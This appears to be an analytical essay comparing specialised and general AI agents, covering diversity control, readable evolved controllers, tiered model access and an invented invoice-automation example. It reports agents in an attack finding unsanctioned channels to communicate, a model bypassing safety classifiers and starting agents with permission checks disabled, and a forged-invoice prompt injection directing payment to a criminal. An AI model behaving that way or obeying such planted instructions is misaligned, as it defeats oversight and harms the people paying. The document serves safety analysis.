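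The usual objection to specialised services is that the danger moves to the interactions between them. Andrew Critch described such a case in a 2021 essay on how a world with many AI systems could fail. In his scenario, automated companies trade with each other, and each does roughly what its owners want. Competition makes the companies faster and harder to supervise, until the economy as a whole no longer serves people and no single company can redirect it. Inspecting any one company's systems would not reveal the problem.

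A related objection is that customers may prefer general agents, even though Drexler's argument shows that they are not technically necessary. Someone who has to coordinate twenty services will be tempted to use one agent to do it, and that agent then needs broad access and a long-term plan.

The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had a bounded task and were each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Their narrow assignment didn't contain them, because the limits on their access were too weak. By contrast, a payment program that refuses large sums works whatever the agents tell each other. Specialisation seems to help control mainly when something outside the agents enforces the boundaries between them. Different training also protects less against shared mistakes than Drexler might have hoped, because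 the errors of current models are strongly correlated.

### Choosing how much diversity to allow

A developer can limit how far specialists drift apart as they learn. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called Diversity Control (DiCo), which they also used for the soccer teams. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a personal deviation:

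$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the shared part, $\pi_{h,i}$ is the deviation of agent $i$, $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the current diversity of the deviations, and $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the level the developer wants.

For example, suppose three pricing agents deviate from a shared price change by −1, 0 and +1 euros. The distances between them are 1, 1 and 2 euros, which average 1.33. If the developer wants a diversity of 0.4, the method multiplies every deviation by 0.4 / 1.33 = 0.3. The agents now deviate by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and the average distance is 0.4.

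Earlier methods added a bonus to the reward when agents differed from each other, so the agents partly learned to pursue the bonus. DiCo leaves the reward alone and restricts the policies. The agents still decide how to use the permitted diversity, and the developer can train teams at several levels of diversity and keep the best team. The method needs continuous actions, such as a force or a price, so it doesn't apply directly to language models that write text.

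It also controls only an average over the observations collected in training, so anyone concerned about rare but serious disagreements still has to look for them separately.

### Evolving controllers that people can read

Evolutionary search usually produces controllers that are hard to understand. Simon Jones, Alan Winfield, Sabine Hauert and Matthew Studley avoided this in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019) by evolving behaviour trees, which arrange simple conditions and actions in a branching plan. A foraging robot's tree might be "if you are carrying food, head for the nest; otherwise, if food is close, pick it up; otherwise, wander." A person can still read the tree after evolution has added, removed and swapped branches.

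Their robots evolved working controllers on their own processors in under 15 minutes. The researchers then worked out why one of the trees succeeded and used that knowledge to improve it substantially by hand. That would be very difficult with an evolved neural network. Restricting controllers to trees may rule out some good behaviours that don't fit into a short tree, and search can also produce trees too long to follow.

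An engineer can't predict what a swarm will do by reading one robot's rules. The drivers on Qi and Guan's ring road all had the same short, sensible instruction and still caused jams. A readable controller still helps after a failure, because the engineer can find the rule responsible and change it without retraining the robot.

### One model with several levels of access

AI companies also offer variants of one model that differ mainly in what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. When Anthropic released them in September 2026, it offered the relaxed biology safeguards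 through a verification programme for life scientists and planned a similar route for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse, such as the development of biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. It says it made the cyber safeguards broad because the model is better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. The company chose a wider safety margin while it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect and block risky exchanges, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. Both versions may look for vulnerabilities in source code.

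Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, which simplifies testing. Anthropic can test Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what ordinary users will encounter. It states which version each evaluation used. The safeguards still need their own tests, and a fault in the weights affects both versions.

Safeguards around a model also depend on the model not bypassing them. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 bypassing safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, and it found no cases of the model pursuing an independent goal.

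*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents a general model and a cybersecurity variant with a "shared core", but does not state that their weights are identical. Google says it restricts the cyber variant to trusted defenders, including government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers, because its cybersecurity safeguards are more permissive. The company also says it prioritised fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them. On an outside test of patching, the variant succeeded 47.2% of the time, close to the 47.8% of a leading rival that costs considerably more.

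An earlier version was more fully specialised. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, the company fine-tuned 3.5 Flash to find and fix vulnerabilities, and planned to offer the result only to governments and trusted partners. Google said the technology could be used for good or harm, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

Test results for a general model carry over better to a variant that differs only in its cyber safeguards than to one whose weights were changed by further training. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card reports that specialist teams outside the development group attacked the general model and that it met the company's launch thresholds for child safety. Such results do not show how either kind of variant handles the requests that the general model blocks.

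### One generalist or five specialists?

Suppose a company wants to automate invoice processing in five steps: reading the document, checking the supplier, looking for fraud, approving the amount and paying. It can use one general agent for all five or a fine-tuned specialist for each. In this invented example, the general agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and each specialist gets its step right 97% of the time.

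If errors at different steps are independent, the general agent processes $0.95^5=77.4\%$ of invoices without a mistake and the specialists process $0.97^5=85.9\%$. But the specialists have to hand each invoice over four times, and if 1% of these handoffs introduce an error, their success rate falls to 82.5%. At an error rate of about 2.6% per handoff, they do no better than the general agent.

The assumption that errors at different steps are independent matters more than the handoffs. If the general agent fails at every step on the same difficult invoices, its errors all fall on 5% of invoices and it handles the other 95% perfectly. Correlated errors make a majority vote less reliable, but they raise the success rate of a chain in which every step must succeed. The company therefore has to measure success on whole invoices, because either design could complete more of them at the same per-step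 accuracy.

Suppose the company uses one set of tests for each job, one for each handoff, one for the whole process, and one set of safety tests for each model.

| | General agent | Five specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Job tests | 5 | 5 |
| Safety tests | 1 | 5 |
| Handoff tests | 0 | 4 |
| Tests of the whole process | 1 | 1 |
| Total before release | 7 | 15 |
| Total for one update of every model | 7 | 23 |

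The last row assumes that the specialists receive their updates at different times. Each update then requires the specialist's job and safety tests, the tests of its one or two handoffs, and another test of the whole process.

How the failure paths compare depends on each agent's permissions. A forged invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay a criminal. The general agent both reads invoices and makes payments, so if it obeys 2% of such instructions, 2% of the attacks succeed. Among the specialists, only the last agent can make payments. Suppose the agent that reads invoices passes on 2% of the instructions. If 2% of those get through the remaining steps, 0.04% of attacks succeed. If the later agents trust its output and 60% get through, 1.2% do.

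This advantage also requires the fixed order. If the five agents can all message each other, an instruction can travel from the reader to the payer by 16 routes instead of one, even without visiting any agent twice. The agents could then skip the fraud check. A payment program with a hard limit would reduce the possible loss under either design.

The company may be able to combine the two designs. Suppose closer testing shows that the general agent is right 98% of the time on each of four steps but only 85% on fraud. If errors are independent, it processes 78.4% of invoices without a mistake. Replacing only the fraud step with a specialist that is right 95% of the time raises this to 85.9%, allowing for two handoffs, and increases the number of test sets from 7 to 10. Replacing the other four steps with specialists that are right 99% of the time would add less than two percentage points and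 require five more test sets.
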